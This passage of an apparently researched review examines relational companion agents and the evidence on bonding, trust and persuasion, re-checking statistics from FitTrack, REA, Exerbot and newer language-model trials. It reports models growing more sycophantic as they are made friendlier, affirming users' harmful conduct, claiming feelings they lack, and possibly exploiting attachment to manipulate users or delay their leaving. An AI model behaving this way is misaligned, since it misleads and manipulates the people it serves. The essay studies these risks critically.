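| Face, voice only or text only, on a shopping website | 48 | More trust in the agent with a face |
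| Face with speech and text, or speech and text only, for older adults | 50 | More trust and perceived social support with a face |
| Virtual counsellor with a face, or text only | 81 | More trust, enjoyment and intention to use with a face |
| Animated agent or voice only, in a group decision | 40 | More rapport and trust with the animated agent |
| Face, voice, text or combinations of them | 72 | No effect on the sense of being with someone |
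| Animated agent or physical robot, for older adults over 30 days | 44 | No difference in working alliance |

 

Most of these results favour a face, but they come from small studies, and only two of the six comparisons, the group decision and the robot, measured the quality of the relationship. Of the 47 studies in the whole review, 39 took measurements straight after the interaction, when a talking face may still have been a novelty. Three of the review's authors also had ties to Soul Machines, an AI company. One was its chief executive, and the company had supported another's doctorate and paid the third for consultancy. The review did report the null results, and it called for more studies before anyone drew firm conclusions.

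A badly designed body can be worse than none. In the experiment with REA, the animated estate agent, people preferred making small talk with her by telephone but discussing business with her on screen. Bickmore and Picard report in *Subtle Expressivity by Relational Agents* that users found her cold and unfriendly, and that her gestures suited social conversation particularly badly. Klein's sympathetic computer changed people's behaviour with no body or voice. A body seems to have helped when it suited the conversation, but it wasn't necessary.

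### How much feeling a companion should show

Yorick Wilks, the computer scientist who led the COMPANIONS project, argued for emotional restraint. His essay *On Being a Victorian Companion* (2010) uses as its model the paid lady's companion of the nineteenth century, who was polite, discreet, cheerful and well informed, and kept her own emotions under control. Her looks hardly mattered. A reserved machine has fewer chances to show the wrong emotion, and it avoids displays that charm people at first but may irritate them over time. It also makes fewer false claims about having feelings.

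Bickmore and Picard made the opposing case. They thought people automatically respond to an agent as if it were a person, and stop when it behaves inappropriately. An agent meant to build a relationship therefore needs the small signals people use with one another, such as leaning closer or looking concerned. A blank face can seem uncaring when the user has just described a bad day. But Bickmore and Picard also warned that every aspect of the agent's appearance and behaviour has to be right, which is a reason to attempt less.

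Brave and colleagues found that an agent's emotion had benefits when it was directed at the user, but not when it was about the agent itself. This suggests a compromise, since a Victorian companion could have shown concern for her employer without breaking the employer's rules. However, showing concern may not be enough to build trust. Loveys and colleagues reviewed a study of 50 people in which a nutrition coach with an expressive face and voice seemed more caring than a neutral one, but people did not trust it more or feel better supported.

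### Empathy in text

Gratch and colleagues recognized that nodding has limits. They cite research on human conversation in which people telling emotional stories expected reactions to the key events and found it hard to tell the story well without them. A listener has to follow the story to react in the right place. The Rapport Agent couldn't do this, but a large language model often can, using only text.

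In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public forum. Health professionals rated about 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with about 5% of the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, so the study didn't test how empathetic doctors can be at their best. The patients themselves didn't rate the answers.

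Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with and then report how heard they felt by the reply they received. They felt more heard by replies an AI had written than by replies from other people, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The Rapport Agent's speakers had believed a human was listening, which may likewise have raised its scores.

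These results can't be compared directly with the older ones because fluency, time spent playing and ratings of empathy are different measures. Even so, a specific reply in plain text appears to make people feel more understood than a well-timed nod from an agent that can't follow the conversation. A face or voice may still strengthen attachment, since some people in the longitudinal study of AI use gave the text-only interface as a reason for not feeling attached.

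Text also limits what a companion can detect. The SimSensei interviewer used cameras to look for signs of distress that a person hadn't mentioned. A text companion has only the user's words and perhaps the time they were sent, so if someone types "I'm fine" while crying, it will probably reply as if they are fine.

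## How a relational agent formed a bond

A relationship has to last through many conversations, and the FitTrack trial of Laura was the first to compare a relational agent with a businesslike version of the same agent over weeks of daily use. Researchers still cite it as evidence that people can bond with a machine. The trial supports that claim, though less firmly than its published statistics suggest.

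### Two Lauras and a control group

Bickmore and Picard recruited healthy adults who wanted to exercise more and had a computer at home. The 101 people who started received $25 at the end and kept their pedometers. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups, balanced by gender.

All three groups recorded their daily activity and steps, saw charts of their progress and read short pages about walking for exercise. The control group did only this, with a second browser window covering the part of the screen where Laura would have appeared. Bickmore notes that these participants did not know she existed. The other two groups also talked to Laura every day about their progress and what was getting in the way of exercise. The relational group's Laura used eight kinds of behaviour meant to build closeness. The non-relational group's Laura offered the same exercise programme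 with those behaviours removed or reduced.

The sessions stopped after 30 days, and the researchers asked about activity again two weeks later. Eighty-nine people finished the month and 84 completed the final survey, with similar dropout in each group.

### The eight behaviours

The most obvious difference was small talk. The relational Laura might ask "So, are you a student?" and then ask where, although the answer had little to do with the user's walking. Bickmore and Picard drew on the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's idea that people build rapport simply by chatting, because talking makes them familiar to each other and gives them common ground.

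She also had daily empathy exchanges. If a user said they weren't feeling great, she replied "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked for more. Studies of doctors had linked empathy to patients who complain less and are more likely to take their medicine. Humour was the third behaviour. Earlier experiments had found that people rated joking computer agents as more likeable, competent and cooperative. For a sample of the genre, Exerbot, an exercise chatbot that Oh, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing physical activity through a relational artificial intelligence chatbot*, asked users to name a sloth's favourite form of exercise. (The answer was "Running late!")

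Exerbot also shows the fourth behaviour, talk about the relationship itself, when it asks, "How do you feel our conversation is going so far?" People use such talk to settle what they expect of each other, particularly early on, and to find out whether something has gone wrong. Bickmore and Picard thought just asking would show concern.

The fifth, continuity, was meant to bridge the time between sessions. Laura would end a session by asking "So, when can we get together again?" and could refer to earlier conversations the next day. This had firm support in research on human conversation, which found that references to a shared past and future are the most reliable sign that two speakers already know each other.

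Two of the behaviours changed Laura's phrasing. She greeted people as a friend would ("Hi Chrissy"), since forms of address signal how close two people are, as *tu* and *vous* do in French. Her requests followed the politeness theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in which people speak less directly when a request is burdensome or the other person is a stranger. Someone might ask a near-stranger, "You wouldn't possibly want to go to the movies, would you?", but could ask a close friend directly. The friendlier Laura was therefore more direct, which the theory counts as less polite.

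The last behaviour was nonverbal immediacy, the movements and distances that people read as signs of liking. The relational Laura appeared closer to the viewer, and the software adjusted how often she gestured, nodded, raised her eyebrows and looked away. While designing her, Bickmore had asked 22 people to rate pictures of her from cold (1) to warm (7). A warm face with a cold posture scored 4.59 and a cold face with a warm posture scored 3.64, so the face seemed to matter more.

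The non-relational Laura had no small talk, empathy exchanges, humour or continuity. She said very little about the relationship, addressed people as a stranger would, and used less expressive body language. Because the eight behaviours changed together, the trial cannot show which of them worked. Bickmore and Picard acknowledged that some may have had no effect.

### A questionnaire from psychotherapy

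The researchers measured the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a 36-item questionnaire that psychotherapists use. A working alliance consists of the bond between a helper and the person being helped, their agreement on tasks, and their agreement on goals. The questionnaire scores each part and the whole.

The bond items cover liking and trust, for example "My relationship with Laura is very important to me." The task items cover whether the user sees the point of Laura's suggestions, and the goal items cover whether she understands what the user is trying to achieve. Bickmore and Picard adapted some of the wording for a machine. For example, they added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement that Laura and the user understood each other, so that people who knew she understood nothing could still answer honestly.

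In therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance on the questionnaire tend to do better on many measures, including how much they drink and whether they keep taking their medication. Some psychologists think the alliance explains why very different therapies work about equally well. But these are correlations, and a client who is already recovering may feel warmer towards the therapist as a result.

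A high bond score also means something different when the helper is a program. Oh and colleagues' version of the scale for Exerbot included the item "I believe the chatbot likes me". A client who believes this about a therapist may be right, but a user who believes it about a chatbot is probably mistaken. A designer who tries to raise the score is partly trying to make that mistake more common.

FitTrack's participants filled in the questionnaire on day 7 and again on day 27.

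### What the relational behaviour changed

On day 27 the relational group gave Laura an average bond score of 4.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.33 in the non-relational group, a difference Bickmore and Picard report as significant. The groups barely differed on tasks (5.21 and 5.11) and had identical averages on goals (4.86), which makes sense, since both versions of Laura had given the same advice. With so little difference on tasks and goals, the groups' overall alliance scores did not differ significantly.

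Even the businesslike Laura scored above the middle of the bond scale, and the relational behaviours added about 0.3 of a point. Much of what people felt towards Laura may have come from meeting her every day to talk about something they cared about. Bickmore and Picard had suggested that routine contact can sustain a relationship without deliberate effort to be friendly.

Other measures showed larger differences. People in the relational group liked Laura more and were more eager to continue working with her, on the last day and two weeks later. In the final conversation, the menu included a plain "Bye." and a sentimental farewell, "Take care Laura, I'll miss you." In the relational group, 69% chose the sentimental farewell, compared with 35% in the other group.

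The farewell was a clever measure because people didn't know they were answering a research question. But the choice took only one click, and a sentimental goodbye fits better after a month of friendly chat than after a month of exercise instructions, so some of the 69% may have been matching Laura's tone. Even among people who had met the businesslike Laura, about a third told her they would miss her.

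In interviews after the trial, three participants, all from the relational group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. But one participant liked "all of the software except for the animated conversation thing", and many found the conversations repetitive. Another participant didn't know whether Laura had feelings but concluded that "it worked for me and I'm happy."

### Checking the statistics

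Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value when the result goes that way. A two-tailed test would have been safer, because relational behaviour could also have made things worse, as the wink and little dance of Microsoft's Clippit had done. In two-tailed tests using the published test statistics, the bond on day 7 (p ≈ 0.09) and the wish to continue two weeks after the end (p ≈ 0.07) are no longer significant. The bond on day 27, liking, the wish to continue on day 30 and the farewell remain significant, although liking only just does.

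A second problem is harder to resolve. The main test statistic, t, is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. In groups of this size, t must reach about 1.7 to be significant on a one-tailed test and 2.0 on a two-tailed test. The last column below gives a simple version of t, calculated from the averages and standard deviations (SDs, a measure of how widely the scores spread) and assuming that the two groups were equal in size.

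| Measure | Non-relational: average (SD) | Relational: average (SD) | Published t | t from a simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 | 4.30 (0.93) | 4.51 (0.80) | 1.75 | 0.9 |
| Bond, day 27 | 4.33 (0.95) | 4.64 (1.00) | 2.26 | 1.2 |
| Overall alliance, day 27 | 4.77 (0.91) | 4.90 (0.80) | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 | 4.61 (1.31) | 5.21 (1.35) | 2.03 | 1.7 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 | 2.04 (0.93) | 2.52 (0.95) | 2.43 | 2.0 |
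| Wish to continue with Laura, day 44 | 2.04 (0.88) | 2.62 (1.05) | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| Share choosing the sentimental farewell | 0.35 (0.49) | 0.69 (0.47) | 2.80 | 2.6 |

The two groups' bond scores on day 27 differ by 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. With 59 people, that implies a t of about 1.2, but the published t is 2.26. A t of 1.2 would not be significant on a one-tailed or two-tailed test. The mismatch does not always favour the relational Laura, since the published t for the wish to continue on day 44 is lower than the one this simple calculation gives.

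The bond score is the result most closely tied to the idea of a relationship, but it is also one of the least secure. The farewell result holds under either calculation, as does the general finding that people wanted to continue with the relational Laura, although the strength of that finding depends on the day and the test. FitTrack is therefore better evidence that relational behaviour makes people want to keep interacting with an agent than that it improves their working relationship with it.

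A trial of this size was also likely to miss modest effects. The researchers planned for 30 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations on a one-tailed test, twice the difference they found in bond.

### Exercise during and after the trial

All three groups became more active during the month, and the two versions of Laura worked equally well. Near the end, the relational group was active for at least 30 minutes on 6.22 days a week and the non-relational group on 6.25. The control group did so on 5.32 days, which was not significantly lower.

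Bickmore and Picard did find an advantage for having either version of Laura among the participants who had been least active. In the final week, those with an agent met the 30-minute goal on 5.66 days, compared with 3.36 for those without. However, the researchers decided on this analysis only after discovering that many participants were already active when they joined. They also selected the subgroup partly by how much people exercised in the first week, when those with an agent had already met Laura. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between groups chosen this way. The groups were also small and uneven, with 19 relational, 11 non-relational and 16 control participants.

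Activity fell once the sessions ended. Two weeks later, 63% of those who completed the study were exercising no more than they had before it began. The evidence is weak for Bickmore and Picard's claim that the drop was sharpest in the relational group, which would be worrying if it meant that those people had come to rely on Laura for motivation. The number of days a week on which people met the 30-minute goal fell by about 2.5 in the relational group, 2.4 in the non-relational group and 2.2 in the control group. Minutes of activity per day fell most in the control group.

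An expert on behaviour change told the researchers that a quick rise followed by a quick fall is typical of face-to-face counselling. They took this as a sign that Laura had reproduced some of the effects of counselling, and suggested weaning people off her gradually. They also remarked that because the automated system was so cheap, people might have no reason to stop using it. That is reasonable for an exercise coach, but a company selling a companion could make the same argument about a product that does its users no good.

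The researchers suggested several reasons why a stronger bond didn't lead to more exercise. The trial may have been too small or too short, or a bond may not be enough unless people also agree more strongly on tasks and goals. The last explanation matters for companions because many of them have no task, so any benefit has to come from the relationship itself.

### Relational style in language models

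Researchers have since run similar comparisons with chatbots based on language models. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations in which a chatbot helps a student whose group has ignored their ideas. The relational chatbot says, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other, which Kim and colleagues call transparent, says things like "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

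Among the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the rest thought them equally good. Parents also preferred the relational chatbot, but less strongly, by 53% to 29%. The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot as more likeable, trustworthy and human-like. The clearest difference was in emotional closeness, where the relational chatbot scored 3.62 on a five-point scale and the transparent one 2.83.

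The adolescents gave the relational chatbot an average of 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. This difference only just missed statistical significance, and it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. That casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful, and that transparency could therefore reduce closeness without reducing support.

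The transparent chatbot was also less personal. It talked about what "many students" feel and what research shows, and it offered no encouragement as personal as "I'm proud you're thinking about trying again". Adolescents may have disliked this impersonal tone rather than the reminder that it was an AI. Laura had shown that a character can be friendly while saying that she is only a computer character. It would have been most useful to test a third version that was warm in tone but open about having no feelings.

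Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable. But their average anxiety score was 51, on a scale where 50 is typical for their age. The small group who preferred the transparent style averaged 45, so they were less anxious than is typical. A relational style may well appeal to troubled adolescents, but most of the others in this study preferred it too.

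Participants in the study did not chat with an agent, so it measured only first impressions. Kim and colleagues cite the week-long trial of Exerbot as evidence that a relational style also builds a bond through use. Exerbot combined written templates with Blender, an early conversational language model that Oh and colleagues had trained further on transcripts of 105 exercise counselling sessions. Twenty-one people used a relational version and 15 used a plain one. The relational version told jokes, expressed empathy and claimed to have a life of its own, including a supportive friend named BodBot.

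Oh and colleagues state in their abstract that users of the relational version reported a stronger bond, but the difference was only "marginally significant" (p = 0.081), and the overall alliance did not differ. The published averages (4.49 and 4.18) and standard deviations imply an even weaker result, with p above 0.2 in a simple two-tailed comparison. Kim and colleagues cite the trial as showing stronger bonds after a week, but it did not establish this.

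Exerbot's other results resemble FitTrack's. Both groups walked more, but the relational group did not improve more than the plain group. The relational group kept up its steps on the final day, when the plain group's fell sharply, but one day is weak evidence. People typed somewhat longer messages to the relational version but completed slightly fewer daily sessions. They also reported a somewhat stronger intention to exercise, but the difference was again not statistically significant. An experiment in the dissertation *Relational Chatbots in Fostering Human-Chatbot Relationships for Health Behavior Change* found that relational behaviour raised this intention indirectly, by making the chatbot seem warmer and improving the relationship. Neither study showed that the intention led to more walking.

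The best modern counterpart to FitTrack is a much larger study by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship, with humour, displays of emotion and personal claims, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The method allowed five levels of friendliness. Users could not easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently, though they often can when a developer sets a model's manner with a written instruction.

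The relationship-seeking versions made people feel more connected and understood than the colder ones did, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. People also felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by about 6 points. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, with a difference of only 0.2 points. FitTrack's trial, one-twentieth the size, had hinted at the same pattern: relational behaviour changes how people feel about an agent much more than how useful they find it.

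Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of relationship-seeking and found that attachment peaked at a moderate level and was lower at the most intense one. FitTrack compared only two settings, so it could not have revealed a peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

The friendly versions lost some of their appeal over the month. At first, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People's sadness at the end of the week grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the AI more while liking it less, and they classify 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependency. They estimate one additional case for every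 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one. The classification is broad because it includes anyone whose liking fell and sadness rose, even by amounts they would hardly have noticed. The month of conversations did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

This trial also included a farewell, which was a better test than FitTrack's. The researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% chose to do it. The friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of those who did so felt worse about it afterwards. People evidently say goodbye out of good manners or curiosity as well as affection, which is a reason to be a little more cautious about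 the 69% who told Laura they would miss her.

Another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied the chatbot's voice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, both the mode and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive at the start tended to become more dependent.

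Kirk and colleagues' model also became more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, as it became friendlier. When they tested it across a wider range of settings than in the trial, its rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest to 89% at the warmest. Some of the attachment in the trial may therefore have been a response to the model agreeing with users.

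## Trust and persuasion

An agent that tells people what they want to hear can do more harm if they also trust it. Researchers have used "trust" to mean at least three things: liking an agent, believing that it is competent, and being willing to act on its advice. These often go together, but someone could be fond of Laura, doubt that she knew anything about sore knees, and still go for a walk because she had asked.

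Part of the confusion comes from combining two fields' definitions of trust. Bickmore and Picard quote social psychologists who define it as an expectation that a partner will care for you and respond to your needs, and computer researchers who define it as a belief that something is reliable. They concluded that users trusted the relational version of Laura more than the businesslike one, but their main evidence was the bond score, which mixes trust with liking. Neither kind of trust has to depend on how good the machine is; in one study they cite, colour and clip art affected how much people trusted an interface.

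### Small talk before a sensitive question

REA, the animated estate agent, had to ask strangers how much they could afford. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that people in conversation try to protect their "face", the positive image of themselves they want others to accept. A question that is too personal for the relationship threatens the listener's face. Bickmore and Cassell give the example of a stranger in the street who asks how much money you have in the bank. Human estate agents avoid the problem by chatting first, and REA's designers wanted REA to do the same.

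Bickmore and Cassell, in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, explain why they thought small talk would build trust. Small talk keeps to safe topics, so it doesn't threaten either person's face, or public self-image. Talking about the weather or the room draws on knowledge both people know they share. Each is expected to agree with the other's remarks or appreciate them, which makes the two seem like-minded. Exchanging short turns smoothly is also pleasant, so it may increase liking. Trust should then grow out of this familiarity, like-mindedness and liking.

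REA's planner used a formula for part of the theory. It calculated the threat in a question by subtracting the depth the conversation had already reached from a rating of how personal the topic was, with a minimum of zero. If money had a rating of 0.7 and the conversation had reached 0.3, for example, asking about money would carry a threat of 0.4. The planner added penalties for changing the subject abruptly and for asking questions too early, then weighed the total against the urgency of REA's business goals.

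Small talk could also steer the conversation. The remark "You know, Boston is certainly more expensive than it used to be" added to the closeness score and moved the topic towards money. When the designers reduced the weight on closeness, REA asked about money right after asking where the client wanted to live.

None of the planner's scores measured trust. The score for like-mindedness was the number of conversational moves REA had made divided by the number available to her, so it rose even if the client disagreed with everything she said. For many of her small-talk lines, the software registered that the client had replied but did not process what the client said. The planner was designed on the assumption that small talk builds trust, and testing that assumption required an experiment.

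### What the REA experiments found

In Bickmore and Cassell's first experiment, 18 people, mostly students, played someone looking for a flat. A hidden operator controlled REA, who made small talk with some participants and discussed only business with the others. Afterwards, all participants rated how much they liked her and filled in a standard trust questionnaire, which covered her character (for example, whether she seemed candid or deceptive) more than her competence.

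The experiment also measured willingness to act. REA first showed each person a flat at twice the price they had said they could afford and told them the price was firm. She then showed them a more suitable flat at 50% above their limit and said its price was negotiable. The questionnaire asked what they would pay for the second flat. Someone who could afford $1,000 a month and offered $1,200 for the $1,500 flat would have moved 40% of the way from their limit to the asking price.

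Extroverts trusted REA more when it made small talk, while introverts trusted it about equally either way. This result is very tentative because the 18 participants were divided by both personality and version, which left only four or five people on average in each group. Small talk had no significant effect on the price people offered.

The larger experiment, with 58 people, compared REA on screen with REA over the telephone. Extroverts again trusted her more when she made small talk, but only on screen. Most of the difference came from the people who saw her on screen and heard no small talk. Introverts trusted this version more than the other versions, and extroverts trusted it less. On the telephone, personality and small talk made essentially no difference to trust.

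Bickmore and Cassell therefore revised their earlier conclusion. On screen, REA smiled little and often looked away, which people may have read as introversion. When she also avoided small talk, her words matched her manner, and introverts may have trusted her because she seemed like them. If this explanation is right, small talk had increased extroverts' trust by making REA seem less introverted, and the gradual process in the model had contributed little.

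The other measures followed different patterns. Extroverts liked REA more when she made small talk and introverts liked her more when she didn't, whether they saw her or only heard her. Extroverts offered more for the flat when they saw her on screen and introverts offered more by telephone, but this difference was not quite significant. Trust did not seem to explain the offers. Bickmore and Cassell suggest that participants had no reason to think hard about their offers, because they were bidding imaginary money on cartoon flats.

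The trust result also fell just short of significance (p < 0.06). The researchers collected more than twenty ratings and compared them by personality, medium, small talk and how often people took the initiative. With so many comparisons, chance would probably produce several striking differences. The experiments are good evidence that people react differently to a chatty agent, but they do not establish that small talk builds trust.

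### A nurse with time to explain

In *Taking the Time to Care*, Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack describe a later agent whose advice mattered more, a virtual nurse for hospital patients with low health literacy, who have difficulty reading and following medical instructions. According to Boston University, about 36% of American adults have inadequate health literacy.

The nurse, Louise, appeared on a touch screen that staff could wheel to the bedside. She went through a booklet of instructions for after the patient left hospital, covering medicines, appointments, diet and exercise. The patient held a printed copy while Louise pointed to items in the on-screen version. The software composed her lines from the patient's medical data and questions. The Engineer's *Virtual nurse* reports that patients typically spent about 30 minutes with her.

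Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack report that most of the low-literacy patients said they would rather get this information from Louise than from their doctor or nurse. They appreciated the time and attention she gave them. *Using technology to engage hospitalised patients in their care*, a review, describes a test with 19 patients, 42% of whom had inadequate health literacy. All 19 completed the conversation without problems and said they would follow the virtual nurse's advice, and 60% chose to hear more material. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that 74% of patients in a study preferred the virtual nurse. If the figure comes from the same test, it represents 14 people.

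Patients may have preferred Louise because they could ask her to repeat something five times without worrying about seeming stupid or holding up a busy ward, rather than because they believed she knew more than a doctor. They did regard her as an additional authoritative source, which is closer to a belief in her competence. Their promise in hospital to follow her advice expressed a willingness to act on it, but doesn't show whether they took the right pills at home.

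Trusting Louise was fairly safe because she explained a plan that the hospital had already prepared. The hospital's reputation may also have made patients more willing to trust her. In *How does a virtual human earn your trust?* (2022), You, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 17 students, mostly in computing, about confiding in people and in virtual humans. The students associated trust in a person with qualities such as honesty, confidentiality and relevant experience. For a virtual human, they cared more about data security, accurate information and the expertise of the organisation behind it. One student said they would be "completely willing" to disclose personal information if a trusted institution ran the system.

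The people who accept embodied agents most readily may also find it hardest to check what the agents say. Philip, Dupuy and colleagues (2020), in *Trust and acceptance of a virtual psychiatric interview*, studied 318 outpatients who talked to a virtual medical interviewer. Older and less-educated patients accepted it more than younger and better-educated ones. They may have had more to gain from an interviewer with patience, but their greater acceptance becomes a problem if the agent gives bad advice.

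### Voice assistants and medical questions

Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, studied what happens when people take medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, which were not designed for that purpose. The 54 adult participants read about a medical situation, asked an assistant about it in their own words, and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that each decision could cause.

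One participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri misunderstood and set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that they could drink until 10. The judges rated this as potentially fatal.

People attempted 394 tasks and reached a decision in 168 of them. Forty-nine of these decisions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. The three assistants differed greatly in these results and in how much people trusted them.

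| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trust, from 1 to 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Median likelihood of following its recommendations, from 1 to 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tasks attempted | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Tasks that ended in a decision | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Potentially harmful decisions | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Potentially fatal decisions | 2 | 7 | 18 |

 

People trusted Siri most, and it led to the most potentially harmful decisions, partly because it gave them more to act on. A larger share of the decisions people reached with Google Assistant were potentially harmful (35%, compared with 27% for Siri). People seem to have judged the assistants by whether they produced an answer, which is much easier to notice than whether the answer is right. Siri also displayed the words it had recognised and a list of web pages, and several participants said this increased their trust.

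These numbers don't show how often voice assistants hurt people, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions that were too hard for the assistants, the judges assumed the worst outcome, and nobody acted on the advice. The researchers analysed 44 harmful cases and blamed the assistant for 13, the user for 20 and both for 11. Users often left out an important detail, such as another medicine they were taking, and got a reasonable answer to an incomplete question.

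A current language model would probably handle most of these questions much better, and would be unlikely to set an alarm in response to one about opioids. But it also nearly always gives an answer and shows that it has understood the question, and these signs seem to have led people to trust Siri.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested one of these signs directly. Thirty-two people read medical questions aloud to four simulated assistants, each of which gave potentially harmful advice. Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question, either correctly or garbled. In half the conversations, it also warned that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

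Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 42% of the conversations. They did so in 33 of the 64 that began with a correct paraphrase and 21 of the 64 that began with a garbled one. The evidence for this difference is thin, since the published statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08 on an ordinary two-tailed test. Still, it exposes a weakness in checking with people that the machine has understood them, as Klein's sympathetic computer did. Checking helps people catch misunderstandings, but a machine can understand a question and still give the wrong answer.

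The warning had a clearer effect. After hearing it, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 conversations, compared with 4 of 64 without it. In the other 45 conversations with the warning, they planned to do something else. The warning also made the assistant seem more credible to some participants, including one who liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer".

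### The warning about marketing

Misplaced trust can lead people to follow mistaken advice. In 2005, Bickmore and Picard also worried that someone might exploit that trust on purpose. They warned that agents that earned people's trust over time could give marketers "more potent means of persuasion" than passive advertising. If people came to rely on agents to ground their beliefs, values and emotions, as they do with close friends, the agents could be used to manipulate and possibly even control them. The same article mentions selling as a possible use for relational agents, since good salespeople also build relationships with their clients.

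They cite some evidence that this could work. In an experiment by Youngme Moon, a computer made gradually more intimate statements about itself. People told it more in return and became more likely to buy a product from it. The REA experiments offer less support, because small talk did not significantly raise the price people offered.

Friendly conversation can also help a seller by revealing what the customer is like. Bickmore and Cassell point out that an estate agent who learns that a client drives a minivan may guess that the client has children and look for larger houses near good schools. People tell companions far more about themselves than this. A company could also use people's attachment to a companion for purposes other than selling, such as delaying them when they try to leave.

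According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Bickmore and Picard discuss, a likeable and trustworthy source influences people mainly when a decision matters little to them. When it matters a lot, they pay attention to the arguments instead. If this is right, a companion could more easily influence which shampoo someone buys than whether they divorce. But paying attention helps only if people can judge the arguments. One participant in the 2018 study looked up definitions of ginseng and Coumadin, a blood thinner, and decided it was safe to combine them, which the judges rated as a potentially fatal decision.

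Bickmore and Picard proposed educating users about what relational agents can do, which they called "one important step" towards preventing manipulation. Bickmore's later studies suggest this would be hard. In 2018, Bickmore and colleagues argued that ordinary people cannot know the full capabilities of a conversational assistant. They recommended that health counselling systems restrict users to fixed choices, as Laura's menus had, so that designers could check every possible answer. The 2021 study added warnings and paraphrases. These measures mostly change the system and require less of users.

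### When the flattery comes from the model

A Stanford study of flattering language models, published in *Science* in March 2026, offers a test of the 2005 warning. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026), the researchers found 11 leading models 49% more sycophantic than people. The models affirmed users even when the users described unethical or harmful behaviour. In three experiments with more than 2,400 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or make amends with the other person.

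Bickmore and Picard were right that an agent could influence people's values and relationships. They expected this influence to come from trust built up over time, but a single interaction was enough. An agent can also have this influence without a marketer behind it. A model could learn to flatter because people prefer agreeable answers, and this could affect their quarrels without anyone intending it.

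The study doesn't confirm the whole warning. A flattering chatbot pushes people further in a direction they already favour, whereas an advertiser often has to change their minds. Someone who accepts that an argument was their partner's fault might still ignore a mattress recommendation. A single session also can't show what happens after months with a companion. The effect might grow, or people might tire of constant agreement, just as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial gradually found the friendly models less engaging.

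Many people could be affected. The Next Web cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Some users probably benefit. Keven Cotton, who works for a theatre company in Washington, said ChatGPT helped him see how he and his wife might have misread each other during a disagreement. He credited earlier therapy with teaching him to use it productively instead of looking for validation.

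Cotton's experience gives some support to Bickmore and Picard's remedy, but it is one man's account. Experiments suggest that education may work better against some kinds of influence than others. Warning people about persuasion helped in the chatbot-labelling experiment, but telling them that a computer's praise was empty made little difference in Fogg and Nass's experiment. Users who know that chatbots flatter people can still believe that a particular compliment is deserved.

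Training the model to disagree when it should may be more effective. But Kirk and colleagues' model became more sycophantic as they made it friendlier, so a company that removes the flattery from a companion may also lose some of the warmth its customers pay for.

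## Self-disclosure to machines

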